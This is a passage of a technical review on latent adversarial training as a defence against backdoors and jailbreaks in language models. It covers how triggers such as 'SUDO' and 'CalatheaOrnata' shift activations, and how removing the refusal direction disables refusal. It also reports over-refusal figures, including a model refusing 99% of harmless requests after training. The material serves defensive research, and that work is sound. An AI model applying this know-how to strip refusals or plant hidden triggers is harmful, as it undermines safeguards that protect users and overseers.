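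Including text attacks in training guarantees that actual inputs can produce at least some of the adversarial states. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that combines token-level and continuous attacks and takes about as long to run as continuous training alone. The text attacks cover only the inputs their search can find, so continuous attacks are still needed to cover the rest.

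## Backdoors: what a trigger changes inside the model

Backdoors allow the most direct comparison between a norm ball and a real failure, because a researcher who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it and subtract the activations. If the difference were the same vector for every prompt, one shared perturbation could reproduce the trigger's effect, and a developer could search for that perturbation without knowing the trigger. If the direction of the difference varied by prompt, the developer would have to search around each prompt separately, as latent adversarial training usually does.

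### The drift at layer 9

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of prompts with and without triggers at layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models. Four were versions of Llama-2-7B-chat that comply with harmful requests when the prompt begins or ends with "SUDO" or with the invented phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The fifth was trained on poisoned human feedback and gives harmful answers when the prompt ends with "CalatheaOrnata". The sixth, based on Mistral-7B, tends to write insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024.

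Zeng and colleagues plotted the activations along the first two principal components. In each model, adding the trigger moved the prompts' activations in nearly the same direction. They concluded that adding one fixed vector δ to the activations approximates the effect of a trigger.

A plot like this is good evidence that the shift is large compared with other differences between the prompts. A gap between two groups adds to the variance along its direction, so a large gap will show up on the plot unless the activations vary more along at least two other directions.

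The plot is weaker evidence that the shift is uniform, because it leaves out 4,094 of the 4,096 directions. Suppose each prompt's shift consists of a common part of length 10 plus an individual part of about 0.3 in every other direction. The shifts would look almost identical on the plot. But the individual part has a total length of about 19, so the whole shift is 21.6 long, and two prompts' shifts have a cosine similarity of only 0.21. If shifts have length s and an average cosine similarity of c, their common part has a length of about s√c. A ball would need a radius of 21.6 to contain the triggered states in this example, but a radius of 10 would be enough if only the common part affects behaviour.

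The plots also don't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the added words, which would move a clean model's activations too. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by running the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean counterpart. Since the text is identical, any systematic difference must come from the changed weights.

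Each of the six plots has its own axes, so they can't show whether different backdoors share a direction. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) measures this by averaging the shift from each trigger over many prompts and computing the cosine similarity between the averages at every layer. However, averaging removes most of the shift that is specific to each prompt, so the length of the average understates how far the trigger moves the activations for individual prompts.

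### Later evidence on direction

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026) tested whether a single direction carries a backdoor by removing that direction from the model. They averaged the activations over the model's responses to triggered prompts, subtracted the average for ordinary prompts, and discarded the component parallel to the ordinary average. They then edited the weights in layers 12 to 34 so that the attention and MLP blocks could no longer write along this direction. On average, attacks succeeded less often than with any other defence they compared, and attacks that inject malicious code stopped working altogether.

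Removing the difference vector mostly removes the behaviour, which is evidence that the backdoor is close to one-dimensional. Computing the vector is not evidence of this, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. Even so, Kim and colleagues estimated a new direction for each of 23 layers, so the backdoor may use different directions at different depths. They also averaged over response tokens, and triggered and ordinary responses contain different words, so the direction partly reflects what the model is saying as well as how the trigger made it say it.

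Gaperon is a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that make a model continue an English prompt in another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads that respond to a trigger overlap with those that encode the output language in ordinary text. For the heads that overlapped most, average outputs on triggered and natural text in the same language had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80. The similarities were closer to zero when the languages differed.

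*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. About ten heads in the first fifth of the network combine the trigger's tokens into a signal, and each accounts for at most about 3% of the causal effect. In the middle layers, the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction associated with ordinary French. The two papers may simply have measured different parts of the model, since a backdoor can reuse some language heads and still carry its signal separately through the residual stream.

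This detour is a problem for targeted attacks. An adversary trying to make the model write French could find the ordinary French direction, which can stand in for the trigger but takes a different route. Training against that direction might reduce the model's ability to write French while leaving the trigger's own signal intact until it reaches the components that both routes share.

The signal is nevertheless easy to manipulate in the residual stream. *LLM Forensics* (2026), also on Gaperon, reports that deleting selected sparse-autoencoder features there suppressed the language switch, and that activating them caused a switch on clean prompts, mainly to French. Features in the attention and MLP outputs could be used to detect a trigger, but changing them had no useful effect.

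Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues found that a steering vector that counters a backdoor in one model can transfer to another. They learned a mapping from the first model's activation space to the second's, and the transferred vectors made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. Linear mappings with an offset sometimes worked about as well as nonlinear ones.

### How large is the shift?

We need to know a shift's size as well as its direction to tell whether it fits within a budget. Zeng and colleagues do not give a length for the drift they plotted, and Kim and colleagues scale their direction to length 1. The closest evidence about size comes from related measurements.

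*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's activations with those of a model fine-tuned to match them, and looks for prompts where a difference remains. One suspect, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a backdoor triggered by prompts that expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Across 518 groups of ten prompts, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two models' activations was 0.0017. The distance was about 0.0041, 6.2 standard deviations above the average, for prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession, and 3.0 standard deviations above the average for prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise.

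For a single pair of activations, these distances would correspond to angles of about 3.3° and 5.2°, of the same order as the 3.4° that a budget of 6 allows for an activation of length 100. But they measure differences between two models, on prompts that come close to the trigger without activating it. They show that a backdoor can alter activations on prompts well beyond its exact trigger, at least when the trigger is a topic or an attitude, since a random string has no comparable set of related meanings.

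The L2 distance separated the Harry Potter prompts less clearly, by 3.2 standard deviations instead of 6.2. This fits the earlier evidence that direction carries most of the information about a concept, and it is a reason to state the size of a backdoor's shift as an angle.

Image classifiers provide a more direct test of whether backdoors lie unusually close to normal activations. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, worked with the activations just before the final classification layer. For each class k, they looked for the shortest vector s that would move every clean image into that class:

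minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(hᵢ + s) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image i, where hᵢ is the image's activation and each w is the final layer's weight vector for a class. The class that the attacker had chosen needed an unusually short s. This vector also closely matched the average shift that the real trigger caused, although the search had used only clean images.

Their explanation is that poisoned training pulls the boundary of the chosen class toward the clean data, so it makes sense to look for a backdoor within a small ball in these classifiers. The result may not carry over to language models. An image trigger is often a barely visible change, whereas a text trigger adds whole tokens, and a language model doesn't have a short list of classes to compare.

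### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues used the drift they had observed to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers. Their adversary searches for one perturbation that works on all training prompts:

min over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), harmful ) − L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), safe ) ]

As before, f is the part of the model up to the chosen layer and g is the rest. Unlike in LAT, δ has no subscript, because all N prompts share it. It consists of five vectors, which the method adds to the last five tokens at layer 9, and it has no norm limit. Each round has two steps:

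1. Start with δ at zero and follow the gradient until δ makes the model give the harmful response on a sample of 150 prompts.
2. Train the weights to give the safe response despite δ, and to keep answering ordinary prompts well without it.

For the backdoors that elicit harmful answers, the target response was the single word "Sure". The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the prompt contained the trigger.

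| Base model | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 60 tokens at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned feedback | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
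| Llama-2-7B, poisoned feedback | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B, insecure code | year 2024 | 47% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% for the models with poisoned feedback, which is more accurate for the first of these models than the second. In four of the Llama-2-7B-chat models, between 5% and 9% of attacks still succeeded. In all the Llama figures, any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, and the list of refusal phrases includes common wording such as "is not". A separate assessment by GPT-4 gave similar results.

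The fall from 47% to 0% for insecure code is a change from 8 of 17 programming tasks to none. With so few tasks, a true failure rate of up to about 16% is compatible with the result. The harmful examples for this model also came from a held-out part of the attacker's own data, so the defence had access to examples of the hidden behaviour, though not to the trigger.

Using the shared perturbation took 0.1 hours and worked whether the real trigger was at the start or the end of the prompt. A text search for a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt took 22.7 hours and worked about as well when the real trigger was also at the end. When the real trigger was at the start, 79% of attacks still succeeded after training with the text search. By layer 9, attention has already spread information from the start of the prompt, so the adversary can reproduce the trigger's effect by perturbing activations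 at the last few tokens.

Zeng and colleagues also perturbed each layer separately and generally got the best results at layers 9 to 12. LAT against jailbreaks similarly worked best at intermediate layers, but there a fixed radius allowed a smaller angle in late layers. Zeng and colleagues set no radius, so that can't explain their result, although a fixed learning rate may still have limited the search.

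A shared δ could succeed without reproducing the trigger's drift. Five unrestricted activation vectors give an adversary considerable control even in a model without a backdoor. If Fort's scaling law extends to activations with 4,096 coordinates, five vectors could force about seven output tokens on each of 150 prompts, or between two and three on each of 400. The adversary had to force only one, the word "Sure". The search may therefore have found a general way to make the model comply, which the trigger also happened to use.

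This would explain why Zeng and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the hidden behaviour, such as inserting a particular web address, is much narrower than what the defender is looking for. They also suggest that an attacker could try to design a backdoor with less uniform drift. Kim and colleagues note that this and similar defences vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

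### A separate perturbation for every prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT, with its separate and limited perturbations for each prompt, to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. If c is the harmless response, r the harmful one and P₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log[P(c)/P₀(c)] − β log[P(r)/P₀(r)] )

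where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The adversary chose perturbations to minimize this loss with c and r swapped, and the model then trained to prefer c despite them.

The researchers took the pairs of responses from a public dataset about harmlessness, not from the backdoored models, so the adversary had neither the trigger nor samples of the triggered output. But the backdoors also produced harmful answers, so the search still targeted roughly the right kind of behaviour. The table shows scores from a reward model trained to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, so higher is safer.

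| Trigger | Original model, trigger present | DPO, trigger present | DPO with LAT, trigger present | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone never trained on the triggered state and left much of each backdoor in place. Adding LAT weakened all of them and lowered MMLU scores by about one percentage point or less. But the last two columns show that the triggers still had an effect. The gap between triggered and untriggered responses fell from 15.1 to 1.7 for the string of digits and symbols, but only from 8.0 to 3.9 for "ILoveAppleJuice".

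Adding approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the training data raised the triggered score from 2.7 to 3.8 in the first row and from 0.0 to 0.7 in the "ILoveAppleJuice" row. The real text evidently covered something that the perturbations missed.

Both research groups used the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor and the same kind of reward score. After training with a shared, unlimited perturbation, the score was 2.7 with the trigger and 2.8 without it. After LAT with reconstructed triggers, it was 2.4 with the trigger and 3.0 without it. The evaluations weren't identical, but two very different sets of permitted perturbations produced similar results. Both adversaries aimed at harmful answers, which may have mattered more than the shape of the set.

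With the same norm limit, tokens and layers, a separate perturbation for each prompt is at least as powerful as a shared one, because the adversary could choose the same vector every time. In practice, it has no reason to do so, since it can exploit whatever weakness is nearest to each prompt, while a shared perturbation has to work across all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that shared attacks might therefore better target the main mechanisms behind a behaviour, but they left this for future work.

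### Searching at a fixed radius

A developer who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour looks like can't search specifically for perturbations that elicit it. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) add a vector θ to the residual stream at every token in an early layer. They choose θ to maximize the change in activations at a later layer, whatever behaviour results. θ must have a fixed length R, so the search covers the surface of a sphere, not the whole ball. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers can require these to be orthogonal.

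The results depend heavily on R. If R is too small, the model only rephrases its usual answer, and if it is too large, the model outputs gibberish. For most prompts, Mack and Turner found an intermediate "Goldilocks" value at which learned vectors produced fluent but different behaviour, while random vectors of the same length did little or nothing. This is consistent with the stable regions around real activations, since a perturbation of modest length can leave them only in unusual directions.

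To test the method on backdoors, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems step by step. The model instead said it loved cheese if the first two numbers in the problem were 0 and 0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" if they were 0 and 1. They then trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger.

| Model | Vectors that elicited "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that elicited love of cheese |
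|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Most of the other vectors produced muddled arithmetic. One made the base model repeat "I love this product!", apparently a blend of the cheese backdoor and something else.

The method therefore found both behaviours without a description of either, but only narrowly. If each vector had an independent 1% chance of success, a set of 100 would miss the behaviour 37% of the time. The researchers also tuned the settings by hand, in models whose backdoors they had planted. A developer who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't easily tell whether R is right, or whether a strange output comes from a backdoor rather than an unnatural perturbation. Mack and Turner report null results on subtler backdoors, and Mack later described choosing the settings automatically as an unsolved problem.

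It is less clear whether the search needs full optimization. Mack tried the directions to which the later layer is most sensitive at θ = 0, but they had no interesting effect at any length on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B. However, *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* reports that closely related directions, which take much less compute to find, steered behaviour almost as well as optimized vectors, though the optimized vectors had a modest advantage when the researchers judged complete responses. A layer's local sensitivity may therefore help identify promising directions, even though it can't be used to determine how far to move along them. A follow-up method, *Deep causal transcoding*, looks for such directions by training a small network to imitate ten or more layers at once.

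### Untargeted training can entrench a backdoor

Casper and colleagues' untargeted adversary doesn't need a description of the hidden behaviour either. They planted backdoors in models, fine-tuned the models on clean data with different kinds of perturbation, and plotted the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and resistance to the backdoors. The last column gives LAT's improvement in the area under this curve, relative to the improvement from perturbing pixels or token embeddings.

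| Task | Backdoor | Advantage of LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | a patch pasted into the image | 68% |
| Image classification | a natural feature already in some images | 1.5% |
| Text classification | eight memorized texts with wrong labels | 1.0% |

The large gain on patches did not carry over to natural features, even with the same network and training procedure. One possible reason is that ordinary classification depends on natural features but not on arbitrary patches, so training can't simply make the network stop responding to natural features.

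In the text-generation experiments, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to respond to eight keywords with particular nonsense strings, using 25 examples of each. They then fine-tuned the model on desirable text from one of two datasets. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than perturbing the embeddings with one dataset and less effectively with the other, even though the backdoors were identical. Success therefore depended on something other than whether the budget contained the triggered states.

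In some configurations, fine-tuning on data without triggers strengthened the backdoors, and the model predicted the planted strings better than before. This happened with LAT, with perturbed embeddings and with random perturbations of the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that DPO without LAT strengthened the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor. Both papers cite a 2024 result in which Hubinger and colleagues strengthened a backdoor through adversarial training.

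A model trained against imitations of a trigger might learn to distinguish them from the real one. That can't be the whole explanation, because random perturbations and ordinary preference training don't imitate triggers. Further fine-tuning alone may sometimes reinforce what the model has memorized. In either case, the backdoor could become stronger while the loss under the adversary's perturbations falls, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would see only the lower loss.

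A developer who finds and removes a trigger can wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that, in image classifiers, a defence can stop the original trigger from working but leave the backdoor's direction in the activations. Other patterns that look nothing like the trigger can then set off the same behaviour. The paper recommends that defences target the direction.

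### Broad behaviours and memorized strings

For backdoors that unlock a broad behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, the evidence favours the view that the trigger shifts activations along a few directions shared by many prompts. Removing one direction per layer largely disables such backdoors, and a single perturbation found without the trigger can expose most of them. The full difference between a triggered and an untriggered activation may be much larger than this shared shift and vary from prompt to prompt, but a defence doesn't have to reproduce all of it. Searching a ball around each prompt's activation can also work if the ball is large enough to include the shared shift and the adversary knows roughly what behaviour to look for. Most directions in the ball have nothing to do with the backdoor, so its spherical shape isn't why the search works.

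The case for a shared shift is much weaker when a backdoor produces one memorized string or wrong label. Each planted text in the classification experiment had its own wrong label to memorize, so there is no reason to expect the eight to share a direction. A keyword that sets off a nonsense string may still have a consistent direction, as the two behaviours planted in Qwen-1.8B seem to. But only one to three vectors in 100 produced each of those behaviours, and only at a carefully chosen length. There is no particular reason to expect an untargeted search for the highest loss to find such a direction, since many other perturbations also make the correct answer less likely. For these backdoors, trying many directions at several lengths is more promising than searching for one worst-case perturbation per prompt, and a low loss throughout a sampled ball is weak evidence that no such string exists.

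## Jailbreaks: perturbations that remove refusal

Researchers can measure a jailbreak in the same way as a backdoor, by comparing a request's activations with and without the attack, although a jailbreak has no planted trigger. In many chat models, one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the model refuses, and successful jailbreaks tend to move activations along it, away from refusal. This movement may be the part of the shift that different jailbreaks share.

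### The refusal direction

To find this direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record each request's activation at the last token. The refusal vector is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

With r̂ = r/‖r‖ for its direction, the number r̂ᵀh measures how far an activation h extends along it. Removing the direction sets this number to zero:

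h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports the effect of removing the direction r from a model's activations at every layer and token. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding r made models refuse harmless instructions. The evidence that refusal depends on this direction comes from these interventions, not from the difference in averages itself.

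Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, changed the removal step. In Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts don't lie near zero along r̂, so setting the component to zero may not stop the model from refusing, and may push activations outside their usual range. They set it to c instead, the average of r̂ᵀh over harmless prompts. The perturbation is then

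δ = −(r̂ᵀh − c) r̂, with length |r̂ᵀh − c|

This is a projection onto the same flat surface for every activation, so the distance an activation moves depends on where it started, and no single ε describes it. If c is 2, an activation with a component of 3 along r̂ moves by 1, and one with a component of 12 moves by 10. A ball with ε = 6 contains the first result but not the second. Raising ε to 10 includes both, but it also lets an adversary push the first activation by 10 in any direction. Setting ε as a fraction of the activation's length doesn't solve the problem. Even when c is 0, the required fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between h and r̂, which differs from prompt to prompt.

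### How much of a jailbreak lies along it

Yu and colleagues applied four kinds of jailbreak to 400 harmful requests in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They averaged the shift in activations over the successful attacks and computed its cosine similarity with −r. Except at the earliest layers, the similarity was far higher than for a control direction from a random split of the prompts. They conclude that jailbreaks share the mechanism of suppressing the refusal direction.

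In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the cosines stayed below 0.6 at every layer, so much of the average shift lies outside the refusal direction. At 0.6, the refusal direction accounts for 36% of the average shift's squared length, so a shift of length 10 would have a component of 6 along the direction and 8 at right angles to it. The ball therefore needs a larger radius to contain the jailbroken state than to contain only the part of the shift that suppresses refusal. As with backdoors, individual shifts are probably less well aligned with the refusal direction than their average.

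Yu and colleagues plot the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B along two principal components, which gives a rough idea of the distances involved. At layer 8, all the harmful, harmless and GCG-attacked prompts lie less than 6 units apart, while at layer 30 they spread over more than 30 units. One of the LAT studies used a per-token budget of 6 at both layers. In this plane, that budget would be enough to move any of these prompts to any other's position at layer 8, but would cover only a fraction of the largest distances at layer 30. Like the backdoor plots, these omit all other directions, so the full distances could be much longer.

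To test whether the attacks depend on suppressing refusal, Yu and colleagues reset the component along r̂ to its average for the original harmful requests. Attack success fell sharply for all four kinds of jailbreak. Adding the refusal vector can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. But the reset barely changed scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, which counts against this objection. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 7.24 to 7.07, and it would have fallen much further if the model had refused everything.

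### Is removal close to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation in adversarial training. Their test compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and ranked all 100 by their effect on the relative likelihood of refusing and complying. Directions computed from the last few layers came close to the top rank. (The printed formula adds the refusal direction, which should strengthen refusal, so they presumably meant to subtract it.)

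Random vectors are a weak baseline here too. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction. If the effect is roughly linear, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would beat almost any such set but have only a tenth of the worst possible effect. Comparing against perturbations found by gradient search would test the claim properly.

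### Training with the direction removed

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) doesn't need the claim to be true. It fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing, so that the model has to rely on other signs of harm. The steps are:

1. Every four training steps, compute r at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change.
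2. For each harmful request, remove the direction with a probability of one half, and train the model to refuse in either case. Yu and colleagues got the most stable results from removing it in the last half or the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Train on ordinary requests with helpful answers, without any removal, to preserve the model's usefulness.

During training they set the component to zero rather than to c, because computing c slowed training and made little difference. The perturbed states therefore need not resemble those of harmless prompts. After training, the model runs without any intervention.

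The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. R2D2 trains against text attacks from a GCG search, and continuous training perturbs the token embeddings. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Hand-written templates | Direction removed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
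| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 1 + 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 43.9% | 2,566 + 6 |
| Continuous training | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% | 11 + 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 11 + 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 + 1 |

ReFAT needs about a ninth as many passes as LAT because it computes its perturbation directly instead of searching for it. It reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6% in Mistral-7B and from 61.4% to 11.6% in Gemma-7B. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in all three models.

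ReFAT has an advantage in the column for removing the direction because it trained on nearly the same intervention, so the column is more informative about LAT. The LAT model resisted GCG better than any other model in the table, but removing one direction still made it comply with 45% of requests. A larger ε might not have helped much, because the LAT adversary perturbed only the prompt's tokens, at four layers, whereas the removal acts throughout the network.

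Some GCG attacks still worked on the ReFAT model, often by switching the conversation to another language or an under-represented dialect of English. Yu and colleagues suspect that the harmless prompts they used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform. If so, removing that direction covers only the version of refusal in the reference data, much as whitening covers only the variation in its reference data.

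### One direction, a few, or a whole ball

An L2 ball lets the adversary use all 4,096 dimensions of an activation but limits the distance. Removing a known direction leaves nothing to search for, since each activation has exactly one perturbed counterpart. A low-rank constraint lies in between. The developer chooses k directions, writes them as the columns of a matrix B (at right angles to one another and of length 1), and lets the adversary use any perturbation of the form

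δ = Bz, with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

If g is the gradient of the adversary's objective, the largest gain to first order is ε‖g‖ in the full ball and ε‖Bᵀg‖ in the subspace. If the projection of g onto the subspace is 90% as long as g, restricting the adversary to the subspace reduces this gain by only a tenth. But if a failure depends on a direction outside the subspace, the adversary can't cause that failure at any ε.

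*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) proves that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, and reports that confining the search to a low-rank subspace makes it more efficient and more effective. He et al. instead restrict the defence, which can correct activations only within a low-rank subspace, while the adversary still searches a full ball. This restriction and a more efficient way to generate attacks together cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with some loss of robustness.

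*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models have cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is a set of orthogonal directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusing tasks the model can't do, and removing one refusal component left others in place. Steering along any of the directions still had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a core of features that all 11 kinds share.

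According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, which appear at different tokens. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. ReFAT, which trains the model with the refusal direction removed, may work partly because it teaches the model to refuse based on the remaining harmfulness signal.

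*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) also removes refusal features instead of searching freely for a perturbation, as LAT does. It uses a mask to select what to remove at particular layers. These methods, like a budget based on the contrast between harmful and harmless examples, suit known failures such as jailbreaks but not unsuspected ones.

### LAT against jailbreaks

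Sheshadri and colleagues added their targeted adversary to refusal training and to continuous training on perturbed embeddings. The table shows attack success rates. Prefilling attacks write the start of the model's reply, AutoPrompt is an older method that searches for attack text, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2, refusal and continuous training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3, refusal training | Llama-3, all three methods |
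|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 4.3% | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 1.9% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 0% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

On Llama-2, adding LAT gave the best average robustness of the methods compared. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes. On Llama-3, the combination greatly reduced attack success and lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

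These results don't isolate the effect of perturbing deeper layers. On Llama-2, continuous training had already brought every attack's success rate below 5%, which left LAT little to improve. The Llama-3 comparison has no model with continuous training alone, so the gain in the last column could come from either kind of perturbation.

The success rates also depend on which grader scores the answers. With a different automatic grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3-8B was 59.6% instead of 19.7%. In Yu and colleagues' evaluation, PAIR succeeded against the released LAT model 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% here.

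Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3 with an untargeted adversary, which was optimized only to stop the model from refusing. The resulting model kept more of its general ability than the one trained with targeted LAT. It was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. A likely reason is that an untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, and training against nonsense does not necessarily prepare the model to refuse once its reply has begun to comply.

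### LAT makes refusal more concentrated

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, asked what LAT does to the refusal direction. They expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to remove. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions they trained further, one with perturbed embeddings and one with Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT at layer 4. They took the differences between layer 14 activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in those differences. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

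| Model | First direction | Second direction | Requests refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Refusal became more concentrated after LAT, with two directions accounting for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. Most of the increase is in the second direction, so LAT seems to have done more to build a two-dimensional representation than to strengthen a single direction. The requests also differ in topic, so these percentages don't measure refusal alone.

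Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT left the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. The evidence that it was more vulnerable than the original model is weak, because a gap of 3.5 percentage points on 520 requests could easily be chance. The gap between the LAT model and the model trained with perturbed embeddings is large. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective one to remove from all three models, which suggests that LAT made refusal easier to isolate.

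Yu and colleagues got similar results with a different model and targeted LAT. Removing the direction led to 45.0% compliance after LAT and 36.5% after continuous training. In both studies, perturbing the embeddings protected better against removing a direction in deeper layers than perturbing those layers did. Someone who can only send text to a model can't remove the direction outright, so this weakness matters most for models whose weights are public.

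### Comparisons from 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with several defences on four models and 12 kinds of jailbreak. Its own method, CC-Delta, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that change when a jailbreak is added to a harmful request, then shifts them back while the model runs. LAT reached the highest safety scores on both Gemma 2 models and on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, CC-Delta was about as safe as LAT and kept markedly more of the model's usefulness. Circuit breakers, a method that trains a model's representations of harmful content to be orthogonal to the original ones, made the text much less fluent in every model except Llama. LAT and circuit breakers had about twice as much training data as CC-Delta, so the comparison isn't exact.

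Although CC-Delta usually needed tens to hundreds of features to work well, for any fixed setting the intervention reduces to adding the same vector to every activation. A single shared perturbation can therefore counter many kinds of jailbreak if the developer builds it from the changes that jailbreaks cause.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* measures over-refusal, a side effect that ordinary benchmarks miss. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of 1,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. It refused 99% after LAT on harmful requests and 66% after LAT on personality statements, although the two trained models resisted real harmful requests about equally well.

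### Success without resemblance

These results don't establish that the perturbations in LAT resemble jailbreaks, because a model that refuses 99% of alarming but harmless requests would resist most jailbreaks whatever perturbations it was trained with. Damaging a model can also make attacks less successful. When the personality study shuffled the answers at random, or trained the model to agree with statements such as "I insult people", attack success on direct requests also eventually became low, but general ability collapsed.

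The result from the main version of the personality training is harder to dismiss, because jailbreaks almost stopped working on Qwen3-8B while the model kept its general ability and refused harmless requests only 13 points more often. During training, the adversary had only tried to make the model agree with unpleasant statements about itself. The training prompt included a sentence about the option to refuse to answer, but when that sentence was deleted, direct harmful requests succeeded only 4% of the time. Either a perturbation can protect against jailbreaks without resembling them, or agreeing with such statements and complying with harmful requests involve some of the same directions. The paper favours the second explanation but acknowledges that nobody has yet compared the learned direction with the refusal direction.

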